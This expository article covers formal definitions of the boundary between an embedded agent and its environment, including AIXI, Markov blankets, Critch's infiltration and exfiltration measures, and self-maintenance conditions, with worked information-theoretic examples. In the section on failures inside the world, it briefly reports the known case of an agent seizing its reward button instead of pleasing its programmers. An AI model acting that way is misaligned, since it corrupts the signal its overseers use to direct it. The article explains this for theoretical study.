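# Formal definitions of the boundary between an embedded agent and its environment

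## Why it is hard to say where an embedded agent ends

An embedded agent is inside its environment and made of the same stuff. Bacteria, people, robots and programs running on a rented server are all embedded agents, unlike most agents in textbook decision theory. A theory of an embedded agent has to say which part of the world the agent is. Physical laws provide no obvious dividing line, since the molecules of a cell obey the same laws as the water around it, and some molecules will move between the two within a day. Researchers in AI theory, neuroscience and philosophy have therefore tried to define the line mathematically, with information theory and causal graphs. They usually call it a boundary, or in later work a membrane, meaning the part of the world that separates a system's inside from its outside and carries what passes between them.

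### The agent that plays from outside

The standard model of a rational agent avoids the question by fixing the boundary in advance. Its purest version is AIXI, an idealised learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. At each time step, the agent emits an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it considers every program that could be turning its actions into those observations and rewards, gives a program of length $\ell$ the weight $2^{-\ell}$, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. The agent and environment affect each other only through the action, observation and reward at each step.

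*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy (the rule by which it turns its history into its next action). The paper mentions the common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is simulating the player. The Cartesian split is the assumption that agent and environment are separate things, given in advance, that interact only through fixed inputs and outputs.

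Demski and Garrabrant (2018), in *Embedded Agents*, the opening post of a series that became the paper *Embedded Agency* (2019), call the player Alexei and contrast him with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels. She is smaller than her environment, can reason about and modify herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. AIXI has none of these traits. It is uncomputable, while the environments it considers are computable.

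### What goes wrong inside the world

In AIXI's equations, the reward is a symbol that arrives through the channel, but in a real laboratory it would come from a physical object, such as a button that the programmers press. An agent that can reach the button gets more reward by seizing it than by pleasing the programmers. Demski and Garrabrant point out that building the button into the agent, as a sealed box that issues rewards, leaves the same incentive in place. Redrawing the boundary to include the hardware does not change what the agent can reach.

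Hibbard (2014) notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the environment can also spy on a real agent, manipulate it and damage it. AIXI's formalism has no symbol for a hammer blow to the processor, which affects the agent without being an observation. It also has no symbol for the hum of the cooling fan, which can reveal to a person in the next room how hard the processor is working, even though the agent took no action to communicate this.

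A world much larger than the agent may also contain a copy of it, a second machine that runs the same code and has had the same experiences. Suppose the two must each choose whether to cooperate with or betray the other. Demski and Garrabrant remark that whether each machine regards itself as choosing for one or for both depends on how one draws the boundary around "yourself".

Their last case needs only one machine, an agent that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the ten. To work out what taking the five would have brought, it divides the probability of taking the five and getting a given result by the probability of taking the five. Both probabilities are zero, so the answer is undefined. People outside the problem can avoid this by imagining different agents in the same spot and comparing how each one fares.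 But to do that, they must already have divided the universe into an agent and a remainder with an agent-shaped hole, "which is most of the work!"

One approach is to drop the boundary between agent and environment. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest with this in 2012, proposing a model in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment. Wyeth and Hutter think that this model captures every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it makes enough assumptions to be a useful theory of intelligence. Their more cautious variant, joint AIXI, models actions and percepts (observations together with rewards) as a single sequence that one process produces, so the agent's behaviour is as much a part of the world as anything else.

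Joint AIXI can fail at a very easy task. In an environment where each percept just repeats the previous action, there is a sequence of actions on which the model never settles on the pattern, and the probability it gives to the whole run of repeated percepts falls to zero. This is a worst case, because no program could generate the sequence and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose it. A standard rescaling of the probabilities also lets the model learn any deterministic environment. These learning results matter less to the question of where an agent ends than the fact that joint AIXI receives its history already sorted into actions and percepts. Whoever sets up the model must therefore draw the boundary between agent and environment beforehand.

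### What a formal boundary should deliver

These failures suggest what a definition of the boundary would have to do.

- It should pick out the agent from a description of the world that does not mention agents, such as the position of every particle or the state of every cell in a simulation. Demski and Garrabrant complain that game theory splits the world into agent parts and non-agent parts and gives the agents special treatment, which they call "almost as bad" as dualism. A definition that needs to know beforehand which variables belong to the agent has the same fault.
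- It should tolerate leaks. Heat passes through skulls and radio noise escapes from processors, so a definition that insists on perfect separation will find no agents in any world like ours.
- It should follow the agent as it moves and changes matter. A dog crosses the garden, and over the years it swaps most of its atoms for others. Neither a fixed region of space nor a fixed list of particles will keep hold of the dog.
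- It should distinguish input from output, since a wall that merely separates two halves of the world gives no reason to call one side's influence "action" and the other's "perception".
- It should not depend on an arbitrary choice. If two competent observers pick different variables or a different scale and so find different agents, the definition may be describing the observers.

That last demand is the most contested. In *Philosophy and Predictive Processing*, the philosopher Andy Clark argued that the formal boundaries of biological agents are neither unique nor stationary, and he took this to support his view that the mind extends into body and surroundings. The demands also conflict, because a definition that allows more leakage admits more possible boundaries and leaves more to whoever sets the threshold.

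### Independence and shared bits

Nearly all the proposals use the same few tools. One is the causal graph, in which each variable is a node and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first directly influences the second. The arrows never form a loop. Because an agent and its environment influence each other, modellers give every variable a separate node for each moment, so that arrows only run forward in time.

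Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given a third, Z, if $P(x,y \mid z) = P(x \mid z)\,P(y \mid z)$ for every value z that can occur. Put less formally, to anyone who already knows Z, learning X is no help in guessing Y. Conditional mutual information measures how far a system is from that condition:

$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = \sum_{x,y,z} P(x,y,z)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x,y \mid z)}{P(x \mid z)\,P(y \mid z)}$$

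Conditional mutual information is measured in bits. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z. Without Z, the same formula gives ordinary mutual information, the amount of information X and Y share.

In the chain X → B → Y, X is the inside of a system, B is its wall and Y is the outside. X is a fair coin toss, 0 or 1. B copies X with an error probability of 0.1, and Y copies B with the same error probability. X and Y differ when exactly one of the two copies is wrong, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The uncertainty about whether they differ is about 0.68 bits, so Y retains about 0.32 of the one bit in X. If an observer knows B, also knowing X doesn't help predict Y, because Y differs from B with probability 0.1 whatever X was. Therefore $I(X;Y \mid B) = 0$, which means that all the information shared by the inside and the outside passes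 through B.

If the wall leaks, so that Y bypasses it and copies X directly one time in ten but otherwise behaves as before, the inside and the outside now share about 0.006 bits given B. A definition that tolerates leaks needs a graded measure of this kind, but the value here is close to zero even though the bypass occurs in a tenth of all cases.

The probabilities in the example also don't show the direction of influence. If Y were the fair coin toss and the errors occurred on the way back to X, every probability would stay the same. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, state that in general the chain, the reversed chain and the fork in which B causes both X and Y all imply the same independence, so no test of independence can distinguish them. A calculation like the one above can therefore show that B separates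 X from Y, but not whether the inside acts through B or perceives through it. Determining that requires other information, such as the order of events in time.

### When knowing more creates dependence

The second example behaves in the opposite way. Let Z be the exclusive-or of two fair coin tosses, which is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. The coins share no information, so seeing one doesn't help an observer guess the other. But once the observer knows Z, either coin determines the other, and $I(\text{coin 1};\text{coin 2} \mid Z)$ is one bit.

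Z is a collider, a variable caused by two others. *Conditional Independence and Its Representations* (Pearl, Geiger and Verma, 1989) accounts for colliders in d-separation, a rule for using a graph to determine independence. A set of nodes separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them. An ordinary node blocks a path if it is in the set, but a collider blocks a path unless the collider or something downstream of it is in the set.

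This matters for boundaries because we would expect an agent's edge to contain variables that both the inside and the outside influence. The pressure on a fingertip depends on both the hand and the table. Adding such variables to a candidate boundary to make it tighter can instead increase the measured leakage. Conditional mutual information measures what an observer could infer, which is often but not always a sign of influence getting through. The bit that appears between the two coins, for instance, did not travel from one to the other.

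### Pearl's Markov blanket

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the Markov blanket in 1988. A blanket of a variable X is any set of other variables whose values, once known, make X independent of all the remaining variables. In the chain, B alone is a blanket of X. In the coin example, Z is a blanket of the first coin only together with the second coin. Pearl, Geiger and Verma show that, in any causal graph of this kind, a node's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects together form a blanket. In one of their graphs, node 1 causes nodes 2 and 3, which together cause node 4, which causes node 5. The blanket of node 2 is nodes 1, 3 and 4, even though node 3 is neither a cause nor an effect of node 2.

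A variable can have more than one blanket in this sense, because the definition allows unnecessary members. The set of all other variables always qualifies, because no variables remain outside it for the variable to be independent of. *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (2024) gives an example in which one variable has a four-member blanket that contains a three-member one. Pearl calls a blanket with no unnecessary members a Markov boundary, a term that is easy to confuse with the boundary between an agent and its environment.

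One can also look for a blanket without a graph. According to a theorem in *Dynamic Feature Acquisition with Arbitrary Conditional Flows* (2020), a variable belongs to the minimal blanket of another exactly when the two still share information given all the remaining variables. This relies on the probabilities showing every dependence that the graph implies, which can fail when two influences cancel. The condition about the remaining variables is essential, because the first coin and Z share no information by themselves but share one bit given the second coin.

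In practice, the search soon needs more data than is available. For variables with a few discrete values, a standard test statistic is proportional to the estimated conditional mutual information. Averin and colleagues warn that the number of cases to tabulate grows exponentially with the number of conditioning variables. Twenty yes-or-no variables have more than a million combinations, each needing its own count, and a cell membrane has far more than twenty variables.

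Pearl's definition also assumes much of what a theory of embedded agents tries to explain. Someone has to choose the variables and say which of them is X, the independence must be exact, and the blanket isn't divided into inputs and outputs. This is acceptable in statistics, where networks that contain blankets are usually just useful abstractions of something complex, as *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, observes. It is a problem for anyone who wants the blanket to be the edge of a living thing, as the neuroscientist Karl Friston does in his theory of active inference. The AI researcher Andrew Critch faces the same problem. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022) relaxes exact independence to approximate independence and divides the blanket into a part for action and a part for perception.

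## Critch's definition: a boundary that little information bypasses

Critch came to boundaries by thinking about bargaining. In the first post of his sequence, *«Boundaries», Part 1* (July 2022), he argues that utility theory and game theory lack a notion of what belongs to whom. They describe agents by their preferences and omit that living systems need boundaries and work to maintain them. His examples are a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall around a local computer network, and a national border. In each case, the location of the boundary is not just a matter of the system's opinion.

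### What bargaining theory leaves out

Standard solutions to bargaining problems start from a disagreement point, which is the payoffs the parties get if the talks fail. John Nash's solution is the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over those payoffs. Suppose Ann and Ben can split 100 dollars if they agree on a division, and each values every dollar equally. If both would get nothing without a deal, each gets 50 dollars. If Ann would instead get something worth 20 dollars without a deal, and Ben still nothing, the solution maximises (x − 20)(100 − x), where x is her share, and she gets 60 dollars.

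The usual axioms of utility determine a person's utility function only up to a change of scale and a shift of the zero point, so they don't provide this fallback. Someone who knew all of Ann's preferences still wouldn't know which outcome counts as zero for her.

The fallback can also change during the talks. If Ben can credibly threaten to burn Ann's house down, the value of her fallback drops from 20 dollars towards zero, and the split moves back towards 50–50. Critch notes that Nash discussed this limitation in 1953, three years after proposing the solution. A fallback stays constant only if the negotiation can't affect it, and many people have such a fallback at home. Critch therefore suggests that existing physical or conventional boundaries could determine the disagreement point. Part 1 presents this as a research idea and does not derive a new bargaining solution from it.

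One reader objected that Friston's school and the study of autopoiesis (how living things produce and maintain themselves) had long understood why boundaries matter. Critch agreed, but replied that this understanding had not reached fields such as economics and game theory. If boundaries are to supply the zero point that utility functions lack, their definition can't depend on anyone's preferences. Critch posted a definition that meets this requirement in Part 3a of the sequence, on 30 October 2022.

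### The whole world in four parts

The definition starts with $W_t$, the complete state of the world itself at time t, as opposed to an agent's simplified model of it. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one, so the sequence of states is a Markov chain. These transition probabilities and a probability distribution over starting states together give a probability distribution φ over entire histories. Critch knowingly leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics, and doubts that this makes the concept useless.

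Critch's first condition is that a living system is part of this world. He splits the state into four components:

- the viscera V, which are the inside of the system
- the active boundary A, which the viscera mainly control and which we can read as the system's actions
- the passive boundary P, which the environment mainly controls and which we can read as its perceptions
- the environment E, which is everything else.

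The split is a bijection, so every world state corresponds to exactly one combination of V, A, P and E, and vice versa. For example, in a world of four light switches, each switch could be one component, and the 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 combinations would account for all 16 states.

The components don't have to be objects or regions of space. For example, we could describe the four states of two switches by whether the first is on and whether the second is on, or by whether the first is on and whether the two match. The second description also captures everything without double counting, even though "whether they match" isn't located at either switch.

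Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agents*, discusses this difference in *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022). We can sort the world's objects into groups, such as the atoms of Canada and the atoms of the United States, or we can factor the set of the world's possible states, as in the example of the switches. Every sorting of objects yields a factoring of states, but many factorings don't correspond to any sorting of objects. Garrabrant usually prefers factorings because genes, memes and algorithms don't correspond to clearly defined sets of atoms. Critch wanted his concept to cover factorings too, since social boundaries often don't follow the division of the world into particles.

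The bijection requires every combination of values of the four components to be a possible state. Suppose a dish contains exactly ten molecules and is described by how many are inside a cell, in its wall and outside. If three are inside and one is in the wall, six must be outside, so "three inside, one in the wall, nine outside" is not a state of the dish. Anyone applying the definition to this dish would have to choose other variables or add the impossible combinations as states with probability zero.

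### Four missing influences

The second condition is that the boundary approximately separates the viscera from the environment in the causal sense. The third is that the boundary's active part carries influence outward and its passive part carries influence inward. We can make both conditions precise by drawing a causal graph with the viscera (V), active part (A), passive part (P) and environment (E) at one time step and again at the next. Sixteen arrows could run from the first step to the second, and a perfect boundary lacks four of them.

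| Present state of | Can directly affect the next V | the next A | the next P | the next E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viscera (V) | yes | yes | **no** | **no** |
| Active boundary (A) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Passive boundary (P) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Environment (E) | **no** | **no** | yes | yes |

A and P lie between the viscera and the environment. Both A and P can affect either side, but the viscera can directly affect only A, and the environment can directly affect only P. A and P may also affect each other's next state.

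*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) explains Critch's definition in plain language, using the example of light from a lamp. The light activates a person's eyes, which send signals to the brain, but it does not act on the brain directly. For simplicity, the explanation merges A and P into a single boundary. This boundary still separates the inside from the outside, but it no longer distinguishes what the person does from what happens to them.

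Influence takes time to cross such a boundary. A change in the environment reaches P after one step and V after two. Any response appears in A after three steps and affects the environment after four.

### Counting the bits that get past

Because real boundaries leak, Critch measures how far a system is from lacking the four arrows, using conditional mutual information:

$$\mathrm{Infil}(\varphi)=\operatorname{Agg}_{t\ge 0}\; I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t \mid V_t,A_t,P_t\big)$$

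$$\mathrm{Exfil}(\varphi)=\operatorname{Agg}_{t\ge 0}\; I\big((P_{t+1},E_{t+1});\,V_t \mid A_t,P_t,E_t\big)$$

Infiltration is how many bits of information the environment's present state provides about the system's next viscera and actions, to an observer who already knows the system's present viscera, actions and perceptions. It is zero if all outside influence arrives through P. Exfiltration is how many bits the present viscera provide about the next perceptions and environment, to an observer who already knows the present actions, perceptions and environment.

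Agg stands for any way of combining the values at different times, such as an average, an average that discounts later times, or a maximum. If a wall is sealed for 999 steps and lets in one bit on the thousandth, the average infiltration is 0.001 bits but the maximum is one bit. The maximum seems more informative for a knife piercing a person's skin, while the average might be more informative for a chemical that seeps in slowly.

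Critch calls the result an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is a Markov blanket because A and P together separate V from E, approximate because some leakage is allowed, and directed because it has distinct outward and inward channels. He also offers a longer name that includes the word "dynamic", which marks a difference from Pearl's blankets. Pearl's definition requires the inside and outside to be independent given the present boundary. That independence fails when someone reads a sentence and shuts the book, because they still share information with the book that is no longer visible on their skin or in their eyes. Infiltration can still be zero, because the person's memory already contains whatever the book could add to a prediction of what they will do next. Critch's measures cover new influence from one step to the next, not information that passed through the boundary earlier.

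The definition's use of time also fixes the direction of influence, which must run from the present step to the next. Ordinary tests of independence can't distinguish a chain of causes from the same chain reversed. Since the four components contain the complete state of the world, no hidden variable at the present step can produce a misleading correlation. If infiltration is above zero, then the present environment changes the probabilities of what the inside does next.

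### Two earlier measures

The formula for infiltration closely resembles transfer entropy, which the physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000). Transfer entropy is the information that the past of one time series provides about the next value of another, beyond what the second series' own past provides. Schreiber wanted to distinguish information that two systems exchange from information they share because of a common history or common inputs. Ordinary mutual information can't make this distinction, even with a time delay.

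In *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues came closer to Critch's purpose. They wanted a procedure for discovering biological individuals from measurements over time, without assuming that individuals are organisms. Ideally, visitors to another planet could use it with very little idea of what kind of life to expect. In their account, individuality comes in degrees, and individuals can contain other individuals, as cells contain organelles. One of their quantities is $I(S';E \mid S)$, where S is the present system, S′ is its next state and E is the environment. It is zero if knowing the environment doesn't improve a prediction of the system's next state from its present state.

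If S includes a system's sense organs, that quantity rises whenever the system sees something unexpected, so an animal with good eyes appears less closed than a stone. Critch avoids this by leaving the next perceptions out of the first half of the infiltration formula. The environment may affect P to any extent, and only what reaches V or A without passing through P counts as a leak.

### A leaky cell

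A cell with one bit in each of its components is enough to see the measures at work. At every step:

- E is a fresh toss of a fair coin.
- The next P copies the present E.
- The next A copies the present V.
- The next V copies the present P, except that with probability q the wall fails and V copies E directly.

Consider someone who knows V, A and P and wants to predict the next V. It will equal P unless the wall fails and E also happens to differ from P. The first event has probability q and the second has probability 1/2, so the next V differs from P with probability q/2. The observer's uncertainty is h(q/2) bits, where

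$$h(x) = -x\log_2 x-(1-x)\log_2(1-x)$$

is the binary entropy, the uncertainty about an event of probability x.

Now the observer learns E. Half of the time E equals P, and the next V is certain whether or not the wall fails. The other half of the time the observer still doesn't know whether the wall will fail, which leaves h(q) bits of uncertainty. The average is h(q)/2. The next A copies V, which the observer knows already, so it contributes nothing. The infiltration at each step is therefore

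$$h(q/2)-\tfrac{1}{2}h(q).$$

Infiltration is zero for a sealed wall and roughly q/2 bits for small leaks: about 0.005 bits at q = 0.01 and 0.052 bits at q = 0.1. It rises to about 0.31 bits at q = 0.5. At q = 1 the wall blocks nothing, and the whole bit gets in at every step. Exfiltration is zero for every q, because neither the next P nor the next E depends on V.

If we treat V, A and P together as the system, the measure from Krakauer and colleagues is still one bit when the wall is sealed, because the coin toss that P copies is always new information. Critch's infiltration is zero for the same cell.

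Exfiltration occurs if the leak runs outward instead of inward. With probability 0.1 the next E copies V, and otherwise it is a coin toss as before. The next E then matches V with probability 0.55, and exfiltration is 1 − h(0.45), or about 0.007 bits. This is about a seventh of the inward leakage at q = 0.1, although both leaks occur one time in ten. Without an inward leak, the next V would match P exactly, so any departure from P reveals the leak. An outward leak is harder to detect because the next E is otherwise random. A limit on the number of bits leaked is therefore not a limit on how often a boundary fails.

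The length of the time step matters even more. If the cell has both leaks sealed but is observed only at every second step, the value of E still passes to P and then to V between observations, as it should. But the observer sees V take the value that E had at the previous observation, and the value of P recorded at that observation carried no information about it. Infiltration therefore rises from zero to one bit, the same as for a cell with no wall. Critch mentions that one could add a parameter for the resolution of the time steps and says that it isn't crucial to his account, but for this cell it determines whether there is a boundary at all.

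### Leaks that don't register

The leaky cell's environment is especially unpredictable. Suppose instead that E flips with probability r at each step and otherwise keeps its value, and that the wall does nothing (q = 1), so V always copies E directly. P still shows the previous value of E, which predicts the present value well when r is small. The infiltration is h(r), which is one bit when r is 1/2 but 0.08 bits when r is 0.01. If E never changes, the infiltration is zero, even though the environment sets V directly at every step and P plays no part.

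*Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) describes how conditional mutual information can miss a strong causal influence. If X is an exact copy of Z, then $I(X;Y \mid Z)$ must be zero, even when X influences Y strongly, because Z already determines X. In the extreme case of two series that perfectly copy each other at every step, the transfer entropy between them is zero, even though each completely determines the other's next value.

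Janzing and colleagues propose that a measure of causal strength should never be smaller than the conditional mutual information, though it may be larger. They also propose that the strength of an influence should depend only on how the affected variable responds to its direct causes and on the probabilities of those causes. By these standards, if E is equally likely to start as 0 or 1, its influence on V in the wall-less cell is one bit for every value of r. If E never changes, someone could detect this influence only by changing E, or corrupting the signal from E to V, and observing the result. Low infiltration is therefore weak evidence for a good wall if the environment has been quiet or predictable.

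*Information Flows?* (2015) argues more broadly that conditional mutual information can overestimate the flow of information as well as underestimate influence. Overestimation could occur in our cell if the next V were the exclusive-or of P and E. Infiltration would be one bit, but as with the two coin tosses and their exclusive-or, that bit would depend on both inputs jointly and would not have flowed from E alone. For a theory of boundaries, this is a less serious failure than missing a strong influence, because changing E would still change V without going through P, which the wall should prevent.

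Both formulas also miss some influences that the causal graph would rule out. If a single random event sets the next V and the next E to the same value, neither infiltration nor exfiltration detects it, because each formula includes the next state of only one side.

A trivial partition also has zero leakage. If we count the whole world as viscera and give A, P and E only one possible state each, both measures are zero, because there is no environment to leak to or from. A search that only minimised leakage could return this partition. Pearl blankets have a similar trivial case, since the set of all other variables always qualifies as one.

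### Does a boundary divide into actions and perceptions?

Garrabrant praised the definition in the comments under Part 3a, especially for tracking the direction of influence. He had treated the boundary's separation of inside from outside as symmetric, and wrote that the post made clear how important a mistake that was. But he thought the division of the boundary into active and passive parts was wrong.

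Critch proposed instead that the active part be the smallest part of the boundary containing all the information flow from the viscera, and the perceptive part the smallest containing all the flow from the environment. Together these would cover the boundary, but they could overlap. Alternatively, the active part could be wherever the agent thinks of its interventions as taking place, and the perceptive part wherever it thinks of its perceptions as taking place, in which case some of the boundary might belong to neither.

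Critch answered that his definition already allowed for mixed cases, since A only has to be *primarily* controlled by the viscera, and P by the environment. If the boundary is divided into many fine-grained features, he suggested using the Shapley value to decide how much V and E each control every feature. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. With two contributors, each gets the average of what it adds when counted first and when counted second. A feature would belong to A if V had more control over it and to P if E did, so A and P would cover the boundary without overlapping.

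Critch didn't specify what quantity the credit should measure, but information about a feature's next value is a natural candidate. Suppose V and E are independent fair coin tosses, and a feature copies V with probability 0.6 and E otherwise. V alone provides 0.28 bits about the feature, E alone provides 0.12, and both together provide 0.51. The Shapley rule credits V with 0.34 bits and E with 0.18, so the feature belongs to A. The environment still affects the feature directly, which adds 0.24 bits of infiltration. Assigning the feature to P would instead add 0.40 bits of exfiltration. Both assignments leak, and here the Shapley rule picks the one that leaks less.

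If the feature is the exclusive-or of V and E, the rule credits each side with half a bit. This is a tie, and a full bit leaks whichever way we break it.

Garrabrant acknowledged that he had been responding to an older draft and that the post already said roughly what he wanted on this point. He then narrowed his objection to the bijection between the boundary and pairs of actions and perceptions, which he called "especially unrealistic". He wrote that one can always define such a division, but that the resulting categories aren't obviously natural. Depending on how strictly we interpret "controlled by", both sides or neither may control some parts of the boundary. He found the idea of forcing everything into A or P interesting but a little too approximate.

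A finer description can sometimes preserve the division. For example, the hand and the table seem to jointly control the pressure on a fingertip. But if the muscles first move the skin, and the pressure then depends on the skin's position and the table's hardness, we can put the skin's position in A and the pressure in P. The definition allows both A and E to affect the next P, so nothing leaks. This works only if the description has separate variables for position and pressure, and time steps short enough to separate the two events. Garrabrant's objection is therefore strongest where no such intermediate variable exists, or where whoever chose the variables left it out.

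Garrabrant also argued that the theory did not yet need to treat agent and environment differently, even though it should track the two directions of information flow separately. The leakage measures treat them alike. If we swap V with E and A with P, infiltration becomes exfiltration and vice versa, so a pond's boundary against the cell is as good as the cell's against the pond. Any difference between them must come from Critch's fourth condition, which requires the viscera and boundary to make decisions that maintain the arrangement.

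## What makes a bounded thing an agent

A rock has a boundary, its surface, and little that happens outside reaches the inside except through it. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets*, an essay from the MATS research programme, presents this as a basic limitation of describing agents by their boundaries, since a rock's boundary is fairly clear and usually outlasts an animal's. The essay considers requiring the flow of information through the boundary to lie between a lower limit that excludes rocks and an upper limit that excludes pure noise. This requirement would not exclude a security camera, which takes in and sends out a moderate amount of information but which few people would call an agent.

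A reader of the essay replied that people keep their internal states within certain limits by acting on the world. A person's cut heals, for example, while a crack in a rock remains. This point is better than the reader's claim that one hammer blow ends a rock but only injures a person. That is doubtful as a claim about toughness, because a boulder survives blows that would kill a mouse.

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* includes this kind of upkeep as the fourth condition in Critch's definition of a living system. The conditions are that (a) the system is part of the world, (b) it has a separating boundary, (c) the boundary has an active and a passive part, and (d) the boundary and viscera together implement a decision-making process that perpetuates all four conditions. Critch expects such systems to be common because those that decide in favour of their own continuation tend to last. He prefers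 condition (d) to free-energy minimisation, the principle behind active inference, partly because many organisms settle for what is good enough. He avoids the word "agent" because many living systems are not very agentic. Still, only condition (d) mentions decisions, so excluding the rock depends mainly on it.

### A condition that refers to itself

Condition (d) is circular because it requires the system to perpetuate, among other things, condition (d) itself. To find out whether a cell satisfies the condition now, we seem to need to know whether the cell will satisfy it later. Critch acknowledges this circularity and compares it to a fixed point, which is something that a procedure returns unchanged.

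A circular definition is harmless if we can work out what satisfies it without already knowing the answer, as we can for a system with finitely many states. We start with every state in which conditions (a) to (c) hold, remove any state from which the system's rule leads out of the set, and repeat until no such state remains. The result is the largest set of states meeting (a) to (c) that the system never leaves by following its rule. We have to specify the largest set because the empty set also satisfies the circular condition.

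Suppose a cell can store up to three units of food and spends one unit at each step on mending its wall. When the store is empty, the wall fails. If the cell never eats, we first remove the state with no food, then the state with one unit, because it leads to the empty state, and then the states with two and three units in turn, until none remain. If the cell instead takes in two units whenever its store is down to one, we remove only the state with no food.

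Mathematicians call the remaining set a viability kernel. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) reports a similar collapse in a simulated ring-shaped world where acting has costs. With repair switched off, the viability kernel was empty, so no stable agent remained. Switching off the costs changed which sequences of actions were feasible but did not by itself create a stable object.

The circularity also looks less strange when it is spread over time. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, argue that a living system can refer to itself only over time, because the structures that constrain its processes act, decay and regenerate at different speeds. A cell's membrane holds together the enzymes that build its later membrane, so no membrane has to exist before itself.

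### How well a rule fits

Critch avoids the circularity by fixing a candidate decision rule and a time interval, then measuring how well the rule describes the system throughout that interval. A decision rule r takes the present viscera, actions and perceptions, but not the environment, and returns probabilities for the next viscera and actions. The rule could describe an agent that calculates expected utilities, one that accepts the first tolerable option, or something that makes no calculations.

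Description error measures how far the rule's probabilities are from the true ones, which may also depend on the environment. It does not measure the quality of the decisions, so a moth that always flies towards lamps has a very accurate decision rule even if this harms it.

One of Critch's suggested measures is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible outcome, take the logarithm of the true probability divided by the probability that the rule gives, then average over what actually happens. Write X for the present V, A and P together, and Y for the next V and A. The ratio splits into two factors:

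$$\frac{p(y\mid x,e)}{r(y\mid x)}=\frac{p(y\mid x,e)}{p(y\mid x)}\cdot\frac{p(y\mid x)}{r(y\mid x)}$$

Here $p(y\mid x)$ is the system's behaviour averaged over the environments that could accompany x. Taking logarithms and averaging gives

$$\mathrm{Error}(r)=I(Y;E\mid X)+\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,r(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the infiltration at that step, and the second is the rule's misfit to the averaged behaviour. A better rule can reduce the misfit to zero, but no rule can reduce the infiltration, because a rule can't depend on variables it doesn't include.

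In the leaky cell with q = 0.1, the next V matches P with probability 0.95. The rule "copy P with probability 0.95" therefore has no misfit, so its error of 0.052 bits is all infiltration. The rule "copy P with probability 0.9" adds a misfit of about 0.024 bits, for a total of about 0.076 bits. The rule "always copy P" has infinite error because it gives probability zero to a mismatch, which happens with probability 0.05.

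Critch's other suggested measure is the average Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least amount of probability, weighted by how far it moves, that must be moved to turn one into the other. If the two values of V are one unit apart, all three rules have an error of 0.05. So "always copy P" is either hopeless or as good as any other rule, depending on the measure.

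According to Critch, a small total error over a period means that infiltration can't have been large, so the boundary stayed fairly intact. It also means that the system's own states and actions did little to spoil the rule, so its choices were "sufficiently self-preserving".

The decomposition shows how weak this second implication can be. If infiltration is zero and we may use any rule, the system's true probabilities are a rule with no error, whatever the system does. A sealed cell whose inside has died follows the rule "remain inert" perfectly. Condition (d) excludes it only if we restrict the candidate rules, for instance to those that describe a cell feeding and repairing itself. Critch introduces a family of candidate rules but says that the choice of family is not crucial for the post, although it is crucial for distinguishing the living cell from the dead one.

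A situation rule mirrors a decision rule. It predicts the next perceptions and environment from the present actions, perceptions and environment, without using the viscera. Its error is exfiltration plus misfit. In the version of the cell where the next E copies V one time in ten, the best situation rule treats the next E as a fair coin toss, and its only error is the 0.007 bits of exfiltration.

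A situation rule stays accurate only if the environment also leaves the arrangement intact. Critch calls such an environment "sufficiently hospitable" and offers this as a definition of having a niche. A cell in a pond has a niche as long as the pond keeps behaving as ponds normally do. The organism survives only while both rules last, so even a cell that makes excellent decisions will not survive long in a pond that is drying up.

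### Five test cases

We can find a plausible decision rule for each of the following systems, but very different things keep them in existence.

| System | A decision rule that fits | What keeps the system in existence |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | Stay as you are | Strong bonds and slow weathering |
| Thermostat | Heat below 19 °C, stop above 21 °C | A solid casing and the people who service it |
| Candle flame | Melt wax, draw in air, burn | The flame's own heat, while wax and air last |
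| Dormant spore | Stay dormant until nutrients arrive | A dry, protected core |
| Company | Follow procedures and managers' orders | The work of its staff, and the law |

The rock satisfies condition (d) if the condition requires only that an accurate rule stay accurate. Its surface doesn't divide naturally into actions and perceptions, but that is a failure of condition (c). Condition (d) excludes the rock only if "perpetuates" is read causally, to mean that the boundary would fail without the system's actions. Critch's wording suggests this reading, but his error measure can't test it because it uses only what happened, not what would have happened without those actions.

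The thermostat also fails under the causal reading. If someone cuts the wire to the heater, the room gets cold, but the thermostat lasts as long as before. Its actions maintain the room's temperature, a goal its users set. López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that persistence and returning to a preferred state are too permissive as tests of agency, because flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all show them. These systems differ in where the standards for success come from.

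The flame passes the causal test because its heat produces the vapour that keeps it burning. A thin shell of gas can serve as its boundary if the time steps are short, but so can a shell around any litre of still air. The flame therefore maintains itself, unlike the rock, but has hardly any boundary of its own.

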